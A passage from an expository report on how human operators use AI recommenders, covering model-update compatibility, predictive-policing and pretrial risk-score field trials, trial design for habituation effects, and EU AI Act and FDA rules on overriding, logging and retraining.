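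Suppose the software is right in 70% of its disagreements with a radiologist. Accepting its advice in 100 such cases would correct 70 wrong decisions and spoil 30 right ones, a gain of 40. If the radiologist accepts half of the advice regardless of whether it is right, the gain is 20. If the hospital considers the time spent on 100 disagreements as bad as 10 wrong decisions, the advice is worth giving. At an acceptance rate of 20%, the gain is only 8, and the software should withhold the advice. But if the radiologist accepts the same 20% and does so only when the software is right, the gain is 20. The acceptance rate alone is therefore a poor basis for withholding advice.

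Wolczynski and colleagues found that their method added more value than the alternatives and avoided making experts worse off. They used real decision data but simulated the experts' responses, so the result depends on how realistic those simulated responses were. Also, when software withholds a recommendation, as this method can, the log no longer shows how people would respond to it.

### Updates that break what operators have learned

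Operators who work with a model for months learn when to rely on it, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose 60 of every 100 cases are common and 40 are rare, and a model gets all the common cases and 20 of the rare ones right. A clinician has learned to trust it on common cases and to judge rare ones alone, with 90% accuracy, so together they get 60 + 36 = 96 cases right. The developer then retrains the model, and it now gets 52 common cases and 38 rare ones right. Its accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but if the clinician keeps working in the same way, they get only 52 + 36 = 88 cases right together. If the clinician learns the new pattern, judging common cases alone with the same 90% accuracy and trusting the model on rare ones, they get 54 + 38 = 92 right, still fewer than before the update.

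Bansal and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure of this problem, which is the share of cases the old model classified correctly that the new one also classifies correctly. It depends on the threshold at which a risk score becomes a yes or a no, and many hospitals use scores to rank patients without any fixed threshold. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, therefore look at the same pairs as the AUC, each with one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. Their measure is

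rank-based compatibility = pairs that both models order correctly / pairs that the old model orders correctly

In their example, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old model orders 26 correctly and the new one 28, so the AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.93. But the new model gets one of the original 26 wrong, so compatibility is 25/26, or about 96%. Higher accuracy limits how incompatible the new model can be. This one orders only two pairs wrongly, so compatibility could not have been below 24/26.

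Ötles and colleagues also changed how they trained the new model, penalising it for reversing pairs of patients that the old one had ordered correctly. They tested this on predictions of death in hospital, using the records of 8,577 intensive care patients. With one choice of settings, compatibility rose from 0.947 to 0.966, so the share of correctly ordered pairs that the update reversed fell from 5.3% to 3.4%. The AUC fell by 0.009 (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.030 to a rise of 0.011). They report no significant loss, but the interval does not rule out a loss large enough to matter. They did not test whether clinicians make better decisions with a more compatible model. The compatibility measure also counts every pair equally, while a clinician may have learned to rely on the model for only a few kinds of patient.

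*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, from November 2026, shows how much an overall measure can miss. In the update of a hospital admission model mentioned earlier, the new inputs were laboratory results, which some emergency patients did not yet have. The researchers compared the updated model with one retrained on the old inputs. If each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest risk, the results were:

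| Model | Admitted patients flagged | Admitted patients without lab results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old inputs | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Updated with lab results | 38.4% | 4.2% |
| Updated, with separate thresholds | 38.1% | 18.7% |

The update found more of the patients who would be admitted but dropped most of those who had not yet been tested. At a second hospital, the share of untested patients it caught fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. The model had correctly learned that untested patients are less likely to be admitted, and its risk estimates for them became more accurate. But a clinician who had used the old list to spot patients in need of attention would find few untested patients on the new one.

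Penalising incompatibility during training raised the 4.2% only to 11.3%. Another version kept untested patients in exactly the same order as in the original model, so compatibility among them was perfect. But it flagged only 7.3% of the untested patients who would be admitted, because tested patients had moved ahead of them. Reserving for untested patients the share of the list they had under ordinary retraining worked, though less well for Black patients. Among untested Black patients who would be admitted, the list included 11.7%, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining.

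### Compliance as a goal

All these changes could make people more willing to follow advice, but the compliance rate is a poor way to judge them. Software that recommended whatever operators were going to do anyway would achieve full compliance and have no effect. In the hiring experiment, participants followed the Predictive algorithm most often and made the worst decisions of any group with advice. When participants deviated from the other algorithms, they were often hiring engineers they knew to be good. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet likewise write that they aim to improve results, not to increase compliance for its own sake.

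Pressure to comply can also suppress information that only the operators have. A warehouse that penalised deviations would discourage workers from folding clothes to fit smaller boxes than the software recommends, and the software's developers might never learn that it should take folding into account.

But the objection does not apply to every attempt to reduce deviations. When rangers deviate to walk around a lake, the developer learns nothing that a map wouldn't show, and removing such deviations makes the others easier to interpret. Suppose rangers deviate 100 times in a season, 60 times because of terrain, 20 because of tips and 20 because they dislike a long walk. If better routes eliminate the first 60, tips account for half of the remaining deviations instead of a fifth. The developer then has 40 cases to ask the rangers about instead of 100, and each answer is more likely to include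 information the software lacks.

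## Testing a recommender in the field

Developers usually judge a new version of a recommender by how well it predicts stored records. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (RAND, 2014) describes how police in Shreveport, Louisiana, did this with a crime model. The city blocks that the model marked as medium or high risk contained 48% of the property crimes recorded in the second half of 2011. That figure does not show how much crime the police would prevent by using the model, because prevention also depends on whether officers go to the marked blocks and whether their presence deters anyone.

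Suppose the marked blocks contain 40% of a city's burglaries, officers carry out half of the recommended patrols, and a patrol prevents 20% of the burglaries in its block. Burglaries then fall by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4%. With a more accurate model, whose marked blocks contain 50% of burglaries, the reduction would be only 3% if the blocks were so scattered that officers carried out 30% of the patrols.

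If any of the three numbers is close to zero, a trial will find no effect, and evaluators will not be able to tell from the crime figures alone whether the problem was the predictions, the compliance or the patrols. A trial will also find no effect if officers would have patrolled the same blocks anyway, and a trial that is too small may miss a 4% fall in crime.

### Shreveport: a null result with several explanations

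The Shreveport trial ran for seven months in 2012 in six police districts. Three of them, chosen at random from groups with similar crime rates, received maps of the blocks where the model predicted at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the coming month. The other three used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups could pay officers overtime for extra patrols against property crime.

The districts used the predictive maps as planned, but their patrols varied. The plan required commanders to meet monthly to agree on a strategy, but they never did. In two districts under one commander, pairs of officers in dedicated cars stopped people for minor offences and asked them about local thefts. In the third district, officers patrolled alone, also answered ordinary calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Total overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months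 to about 400 in the last four. Officers went on leave, fell ill or preferred other overtime work, and one district was short of cars with air conditioning.

Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in districts with the predictive maps and 24 in those without them, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, so it could easily be due to chance. RAND calculates that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

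In the first four months, property crime in the two districts with dedicated cars fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts, while the third district showed no significant change. This is weak evidence that the programme worked until officers stopped carrying it out, because the three districts' biggest advantage over the comparison districts came in September, after overtime had already dropped by almost two-thirds. RAND also chose the four-month period partly by looking at how crime followed overtime in the same data, and crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by similar amounts in earlier years.

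The results from the end of the trial are also hard to interpret. In November and December, crime rose in the districts with predictive maps relative to the comparison districts. By then the comparison districts had greatly increased their patrols to prevent thefts of holiday presents, using city-wide funds that the trial's rules did not allow the districts with predictive maps to use.

The predictions may have been weak as well. When the department checked the model against the 2011 records, blocks given at least a 60% chance of a crime had a crime in only about 25% of months. The marked blocks also changed little from month to month, and officers who saw a new map said they already knew where the hot spots were. Even if officers had followed the predictions perfectly, they might have gone to much the same places as they would have with an ordinary map.

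### Los Angeles: the same patrols with different maps

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the predictions more directly by changing only the map. The details come from CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime programmes. In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, a crime analyst and the PredPol algorithm each marked 20 boxes, 150 metres across, as likely places for crime. Officers used one of the two maps, chosen at random, for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days of patrols across the divisions.

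Officers visited the boxes when they had time and logged each arrival and departure on a terminal in the car. CrimeSolutions reports that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced burglary and car crime by an average of 7.4% per 1,000 minutes of patrol, compared with patrols using the analysts' maps. *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts*, a summary from the Inter-American Development Bank, gives the reduction as 4.3 crimes a week at average patrol levels.

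Since the same officers used both kinds of map, differences in enthusiasm or tactics are unlikely to explain the result. A rate per 1,000 minutes measures how productive the patrols were, but a force also needs to know how many minutes its officers will spend on them. If the effect is proportional to time, a division that patrols for only 200 minutes would see a reduction of about 1.5%.

The experiment randomized which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers probably had more free time on quiet days, so days with more patrol would tend to have less crime even if patrolling had no effect. Comparing the link between patrol and crime on algorithm days and analyst days removes this bias only if it is equally strong on both. Comparing total crime on the two kinds of day would avoid the problem, but it would include days when officers hardly visited the boxes.

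Switching maps daily also lets the effects of one day's patrols carry over to the next. If thieves stay away from patrolled boxes for a few days, the algorithm's patrols also reduce theft on the analyst's day that follows, and the measured difference between the maps shrinks.

### Philadelphia: the same software with different patrols

The HunchLab trial, whose officers' complaints appeared earlier, varied the police response instead. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 districts to four conditions, five to each. In the first, supervisors told officers about the predicted squares at the start of a shift. In the second and third, supervisors also dedicated a car to the squares, marked in one condition and unmarked in the other. In the fourth, officers policed as usual without seeing the predictions. The trial covered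 property crime for three months, then violent crime for another three after the districts were randomly reassigned. The table shows recorded crime in and around the squares, relative to the districts that policed as usual.

| Police response | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Officers told about the squares | 11% higher | 56% higher |
| Dedicated marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
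| Dedicated unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

Ratcliffe and colleagues found none of these differences statistically significant, although CrimeSolutions describes several of them as significant. For marked cars and property crime, the 95% interval runs from 73% lower to 78% higher. The five comparison districts recorded only 68 property crimes and 24 violent crimes in their target areas during the three months, so a 31% reduction in property crime there would be about 21 crimes.

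Police cars in Philadelphia had no location tracking, so researchers estimated compliance from their ride-alongs in the dedicated cars. In the property crime phase, there were only three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift when at least half of the cars they observed were in the target areas. Officers may have stayed there longer than usual because a researcher was in the back seat. Nobody similarly observed the officers who had only been told about the squares. If telling them didn't reduce crime, we don't know whether they ignored the squares or their visits had no effect.

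The trial also made the software less accurate. HunchLab had to choose three squares in every district on every shift, even where it predicted almost no crime. Its developers added some randomness to the choice because officers in another city had grown bored of returning to the same places. This may have improved compliance, but it sent patrols to squares with lower predicted risk.

### When the comparison group uses its own judgement

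In the Los Angeles Metro trial described earlier, officers caught more fare evaders per half-hour with the TRUSTS schedule (15.52) than with a random one (9.55), although they sometimes replaced the random schedule's choices with their own. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) therefore presents the result as TRUSTS outperforming a random schedule that officers had improved with their own knowledge.

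The officers added little of that knowledge, though, making eight changes in 765 minutes of patrol. Nobody tested the random schedule without changes, so the trial does not show whether these changes helped. It is good evidence that TRUSTS produces more captures than a random schedule with occasional corrections, but weak evidence that it beats experienced officers, because no officers planned a whole shift themselves.

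The fixed order of the schedules is another limitation. Delle Fave and colleagues report running the test in pairs of days, with TRUSTS on the first day and the random schedule on the second. Choosing the order within each pair by coin toss would have kept consistent differences between first and second days from biasing the comparison.

A separate counter-terrorism exercise compared software with human planners. Across ten stations, 23 teams spent three hours following schedules written by people, then another three following schedules from the software. Observers answered 12 questions about security, and their answers favoured the software on 11. But the teams had three hours' practice before they used the software's schedules, and no attack took place, so the observers were rating their impressions of security.

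### Judges with and without a risk score

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a pretrial experiment in four Utah counties that randomized, for each defendant, whether the judge's file included the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). This software uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, then recommends whether to release the defendant without cash bail. It made a recommendation for every defendant, including those whose judges did not see it. The table covers 9,855 first arrests.

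| PSA's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release not recommended, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation agreed with it in 48.3% of cases. Judges who did not see it made the decision it would have recommended in 42.3% of cases, so showing it raised agreement by only six percentage points. An analyst with data only from cases where the recommendation was shown would have attributed all 48.3% to the software.

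Seeing the PSA also raised the share of defendants judges released, from 18.3% to 23.6%. Imai and colleagues give the rate of new arrests within two years for each group in the table. Across all defendants, the combined rate was about 16% when judges did not see the PSA and 17% when they did, a difference that chance could easily produce.

These totals do not show whether judges made better decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) developed a method for comparing a human alone, a human with AI, and the AI alone, and applied it to an earlier PSA trial that Imai and colleagues ran in Wisconsin. The method counts two kinds of error: releasing someone who is then rearrested, and setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. The second kind never appears in the records, because the defendant was not released.

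Randomisation avoids this problem when we compare judges who saw the PSA with judges who did not, because both groups of defendants should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. For each additional such person judges release, they therefore set bail needlessly for one fewer. The argument assumes that showing the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

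For example, out of every 100 defendants in Utah, judges without the PSA released about 16.1 who had no new arrest and 2.2 who did. Judges with the PSA released about 20.6 and 3.0, respectively. Showing the PSA therefore prevented about 4.5 needless bail decisions per 100 defendants and led to about 0.8 more releases followed by an arrest. By these figures, it improved decisions if one such release is less than about five times as bad as one needless bail decision. That threshold is imprecise because the 95% interval for the 0.8 increase runs from about 0.2 to 1.5.

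Evaluating the PSA alone is much harder. In the group whose judges saw it, following it every time would have meant releasing about 64 of every 100 defendants. The judges released 18 of those 64, and about 2 of the 18 had a new arrest. Nobody knows how many of the other 46 would have been arrested if released, so the total under the PSA alone could have been anywhere from about 2 to 48.

Imai and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that they know everything the judges knew. The assumption is more plausible here than in most fields, because Utah judges made these decisions from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the arresting officer's statement. Under this assumption, the researchers can use defendants whom judges released to estimate what would have happened to similar defendants who had to post bail if they had been released. The estimate could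 still be wrong if a judge recognised a defendant's name and remembered something not in the file.

They also argue that predicting new arrests accurately is not enough to recommend a decision. Some defendants would be arrested again whether or not the judge set bail, some only if released without it, and for others bail could make a new arrest more likely. A risk score based on what happens after release cannot distinguish the first group from the second, although bail prevents an arrest only in the second.

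### Habits that carry over between cases

The same Utah judges decided cases with and without the PSA. A judge who has seen it hundreds of times may learn to guess what it would recommend, or become more lenient in general. The decisions without the PSA would then reflect its influence too, and the trial would understate how much it changed judges' behaviour. Imai and colleagues looked for such carry-over in the Wisconsin trial and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai's team acknowledged the test may have been too weak to detect it.

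Wang and Baiocchi's July 2026 paper separates four effects of advice on people who use it repeatedly. The table expands the earlier example of clinicians who gradually learn to ignore alerts. In this example, clinicians who have never had alerts make the right decision in 70% of cases. This rises to 78% when they first get alerts, then falls to 72% after months of alerts and to 66% if the hospital then takes the alerts away.

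| Effect | Clinicians compared | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had alerts, against never had them | 72 − 70 = 2 points |
| Immediate | Getting alerts for the first time, against never had them | 78 − 70 = 8 points |
| Habituation | Always had alerts, against getting them for the first time | 72 − 78 = −6 points |
| Skilling | Just lost alerts after long use, against never had them | 66 − 70 = −4 points |

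The global effect, the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, is what a hospital gains by introducing alerts permanently. A negative skilling effect means clinicians have become worse at deciding alone.

Now suppose a trial tosses a coin for each patient to decide whether the clinician sees an alert. In one of their models, Wang and Baiocchi represent what an operator carries over as a running average of past exposure:

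exposure now = ρ × previous exposure + (1 − ρ) × (1 if the last case came with advice, 0 if not)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the influence of past cases fades. Exposure approaches 1 when every case comes with advice and stays near 0.5 when a coin toss decides which cases do. If habituation and loss of skill are proportional to exposure, the clinicians in this trial have half as much of each as they would with permanent alerts. They decide correctly in 78 − 3 = 75% of cases with an alert and 70 − 2 = 68% of cases without one. The trial therefore measures a benefit of 7 points, although introducing the alerts permanently would bring only 2.

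Including more patients would make the 7-point estimate more precise but no closer to 2 points. Showing alerts in 90% of cases would not help much either, because the clinicians in the comparison would have lost even more of their skill. The results would be 72.6% with an alert and 66.4% without, a difference of 6.2 points.

A coin-toss trial can also underestimate the lasting benefit. Suppose alerts at first confuse clinicians and lower their performance by 2 points, but full experience adds 8 points and has no effect on unaided decisions. The lasting benefit is 6 points, but the trial would measure only −2 + 4 = 2. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, 149 of them medical, and only the 51 mentioned earlier dealt with this kind of change in behaviour.

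One solution is to randomise clinicians instead of patients, so that some always have alerts and others never do. That measures the global effect correctly but not the other three. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some operators always have the advice, some never do, and others either gain or lose it at staggered times. In the fourth month, for example, researchers can compare operators who have never had advice with those who have just gained it, to estimate the immediate effect, and with those who have just lost it, to estimate the skilling effect.

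A trial of this kind with *T* periods needs at least 2*T* operators, one for each pattern, and in practice several times as many for precise results. Randomising operators reduces precision because one operator's cases resemble each other. If 20 clinicians see 100 patients each, and 5% of the variation in outcomes lies between clinicians, the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 336 patients who each saw a different clinician. Staggering the start and end dates leaves even fewer operators for each comparison. A small hospital that only wants to know whether to introduce the alerts would do better with the simpler design.

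Both designs assume that operators do not influence each other, which is doubtful if clinicians on the same ward discuss the alerts. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the software stays the same throughout the trial. A developer who retrained it halfway through could not tell whether habituation or different advice had changed the results. The developer should therefore freeze the model during the trial, but the result may not hold for the next version.

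Even a well-run trial may not show why a recommender's benefit fades. The same negative habituation effect can appear whether clinicians accept every alert or ignore every alert. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing clinicians to find out which is happening, because those who accept every alert need to be more sceptical, while those who ignore them need fewer or better alerts.

### What a trial needs to record

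The software should produce and store a recommendation for every case in the comparison group, without showing it. Researchers can then measure how often people take the recommended action without seeing the recommendation, as in Utah. They can also identify the cases where the advice differs from what people usually do, which are the ones where it can make a difference. Shreveport could have made predictive maps for its comparison districts, kept them from officers, and counted how many of the predicted blocks the officers were already patrolling.

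Trials also need a record of what people did that does not depend on what they were told to do. *The Dallas AVL Experiment* (Weisburd, Groff and colleagues, 2015) used tracking devices in 873 police cars to measure where patrols went. Each week, commanders received reports of the time cars had spent in 116 randomly chosen police beats, but not in another 116. Commanders asked for more patrol in the first group, but the amount delivered did not rise significantly. Weisburd and colleagues think this was because dispatchers kept sending cars to calls elsewhere. In smaller hot spots within the beats, commanders requested no more patrol than in the comparison areas, but officers delivered more, so a record of requests alone would have been wrong for both the beats and the hot spots.

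Operators' reasons matter because the right remedy for low compliance can depend on its cause. The Metro trial's phone app separated changes that officers chose from changes that delays forced on them, which is how we know that the delays averaged 12 minutes. Operators need to give reasons even when they follow the advice, and so do operators in the comparison group.

Exposure is a separate measurement from compliance. It includes whether the operator saw the advice, when they first received it, how many of their earlier cases included it, and, for patrols, how long they stayed. The Los Angeles officers' log of arrivals and departures allowed evaluators to calculate crime per 1,000 minutes, although GPS would have depended less on officers remembering to press a button. Evaluators also need to record past exposure in the comparison group, because an operator who transfers from a district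 with the software may keep habits learned there.

A trial should define outcomes the same way in every group and put the same effort into finding them. In Shreveport, officers in the districts with predictive maps filled in as many as 274 cards a month about people they had stopped, but the department had not collected such cards systematically before, so RAND could not tell whether the number had risen. To limit selective labels, patrol trials should rely on crimes that victims report. The Metro trial counted captures, which rise when officers check more passengers and fall if the patrols persuade people to buy tickets. To find out whether a schedule reduces fare evasion, a separate team would have to check randomly chosen passengers under both schedules, including on trains that were on neither schedule.

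## Legal rules on overriding, record-keeping and retraining

To retrain a recommender safely, developers need records of what it recommended, what operators did and why, but the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not clearly require anyone to keep all three. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets its strictest rules for two kinds of "high-risk" system. The first is software for uses listed in its Annex III, and the second is software that is a safety component of certain regulated products or is itself such a product, as some medical software is.

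The rules on overriding, logs and feedback loops for high-risk AI systems are not binding yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published by then. The European Commission can also limit some of the rules for regulated products where other EU law gives equal protection.

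Some recommenders will stay outside the rules after those dates. According to the 2026 amendment, software intended only to improve efficiency does not perform a safety function, so a parcel company's route planner would probably be high-risk only if Annex III lists its use. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

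The exemption does not specify whether retraining counts as a change in design. For other purposes, the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change not foreseen in the initial assessment that either affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*). If regulators apply a similar test to older systems, a private hospital might install an alert system in 2027 and retrain it for years without coming under the high-risk rules.

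### The power to override

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current rule on human oversight, requires providers, the companies that develop and sell high-risk systems, to design them so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" the output. Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

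These rules give people the means to override advice but do not specifically protect them from punishment for doing so. A warehouse could install an override button and then discipline workers who use it. The workers could argue that they lack the authority Article 26 requires, but the article does not define that term. It also lets deployers decide how to organise oversight, so the warehouse might assign it to a shift supervisor instead of the workers who receive the advice.

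### What the log has to contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The list does not include what the verifiers decided or why.

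Suppose a high-risk system recommends 10 mg of a drug, and a doctor prescribes 5 mg because the patient is frail. Article 12 does not mention the recommendation, the prescription or the reason. A log without the recommendation would not help much with monitoring, so the provider probably has to include it. A regulator could argue that the log also needs the prescription, because monitoring the system's effect requires knowing whether doctors follow it. The argument for requiring the reason is weaker, because software cannot record it automatically unless the doctor enters it.

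The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI make high-risk decisions together. Its proposed log would also record when people checked the system, when authority passed from one party to another, and who owned the final decision. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a compliance guide, suggests logging users' changes as well as the system's outputs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends documenting the reviewer's name and what triggers an intervention. All three are advice, so a company that ignored them would not necessarily be breaking the law.

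Deployers must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise. Six months may be too short for retraining. The Utah researchers counted new arrests over two years, so a court that deleted its logs after six months could not match most of its recommendations to those outcomes. The duty covers only logs that the system generates automatically and that the deployer controls, so if the doctor explains the lower dose in a separate patient record, this rule does not require the hospital to keep the explanation.

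The provider of an AI system may not receive the deployer's logs. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider "where relevant", but not to hand over every log. This duty does not require police forces to share sensitive operational data, so a company retraining a system that recommends patrols might never learn where officers went.

### Software that continues to learn

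Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. The provider must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect the system's future inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain.

A model that updates itself after every case clearly continues to learn, but the article does not specify whether this also applies to a model that stays fixed until its developer retrains it and releases a new version. The same feedback can affect both kinds of model. In the earlier example of patients with a 40% risk of a complication, successful treatment lowered the recorded risk to 26%, and the retrained model stopped issuing alerts. That could happen whether the developer retrained the model nightly or yearly.

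The phrase "possibly biased outputs" also fits that example poorly, because the original alerts were correct. A regulator could call the new estimate of 26% a biased output, but the patients would already have lost their alerts by the time the model produced it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies wider legal shortcomings in Article 15. The remaining technical standards may clarify what providers must do.

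The 2026 amendment also lets organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. It specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs for deployers of high-risk systems and for anyone providing or using other AI systems. Strict safeguards apply, and the permission does not oblige these groups to look for bias.

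### Planning medical updates in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices, and manufacturers need its review before making certain changes. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get future changes authorised in advance. Updates covered by an authorised plan do not need a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025.

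Jha, in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, lists the three parts of a plan:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their impact.

For a model that predicts complications, the description might specify annual retraining on new hospital records. The protocol would specify which records to use and what tests the new version must pass, and the impact assessment would cover what could go wrong.

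A plan could have all three parts and still allow a harmful update. For example, the protocol might accept a new version if its predicted risks match the complication rates in the latest records. The model above that predicts a 26% risk would then pass, because 26% of the patients in those records had the complication. To prevent this, the protocol could require testing on patients whose scores the hospital had randomly withheld, or a correction for the effect of treatment. For both, the manufacturer would need to know which patients' clinicians had seen a score. For the correction, it would also need to know which patients had been treated.

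The guidance is not binding. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". But manufacturers must still submit any change that needs FDA review and falls outside the authorised plan. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, so more guidance may follow. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes a document from an international forum of medical device regulators that sets out principles for countries that want to adopt similar plans.

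### Malpractice and the pressure to comply

A doctor may be free to override software but afraid of being sued for doing so. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might judge such a doctor in a June 2025 *NEJM AI* study. It had more than 1,300 participants (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025), all eligible for jury duty in the United States (Cheng and Shroff, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 2025).

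*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which participants considered hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a CT scan. In one case, the patient had a brain bleed and suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the patient had lung cancer and died. When an AI system had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist that nothing was wrong. Some participants would have blamed the radiologist anyway, so the two percentages don't measure the effect of the AI.

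Participants were also less likely to side against the radiologist if they knew the AI's error rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 9 of those and 99 of the 990 normal scans. Only 9 of its 108 flags (about 8%) are correct, so a radiologist who rejects one is usually right. But patients sue over the bleeds radiologists miss, so jurors who don't know the error rate may think rejecting a flag is more careless than it is.

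Bernstein worries that radiologists will respond by ordering unnecessary scans. If they ordered a follow-up for every flag in this example, 99 patients would have one they did not need. The log would contain 108 accepted recommendations, and a developer could not tell which ones the radiologists had followed only to avoid a lawsuit. However, the study measured the opinions of mock jurors and did not test how often radiologists change their decisions for legal reasons.

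An older experiment also suggests that following AI advice can be legally safer. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes a survey in which 2,000 US adults each judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The advice was about a chemotherapy dose, according to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to depart from it did not make doctors safer.

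In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws might not help the radiologists in Bernstein's cases, who overruled an AI that was right.

### What clinicians write down

Fear of a lawsuit could also distort the reasons clinicians record. The note "no time to discuss this today" would help a developer, who could discard the override as a workflow problem, but it would look bad in court. A clinician might instead write "not suitable for this patient" or leave the reason blank.

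Suppose clinicians override 100 recommendations, 40 because they lack time and 60 because of something they know about the patient. If they record half of the first group as patient-specific, the log will list 20 overrides for lack of time and 80 for patient-specific reasons. A developer who discards the 20 and retrains on the 80 will still be using 20 overrides that had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. A legal duty to record reasons would not fix this, and might lead clinicians to write more stock phrases. Lawmakers could bar courts from using reasons that clinicians give solely for retraining, but patients harmed by a careless override might then lose evidence they need.

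Changing when clinicians see the AI's result may help both them and developers. Bernstein and the law professor Brian Sheppard ran another experiment about a missed brain bleed, randomly assigning participants to one of two scenarios (AJMC, 2026). The radiologist missed the bleed in both, but read the scan once in the first and both before and after seeing the AI's result in the second. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two.

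The first of the two readings would also give a developer an opinion the AI had not influenced. The hospital would have to keep that reading separately from the final report, and radiologists would need time to read each scan twice.
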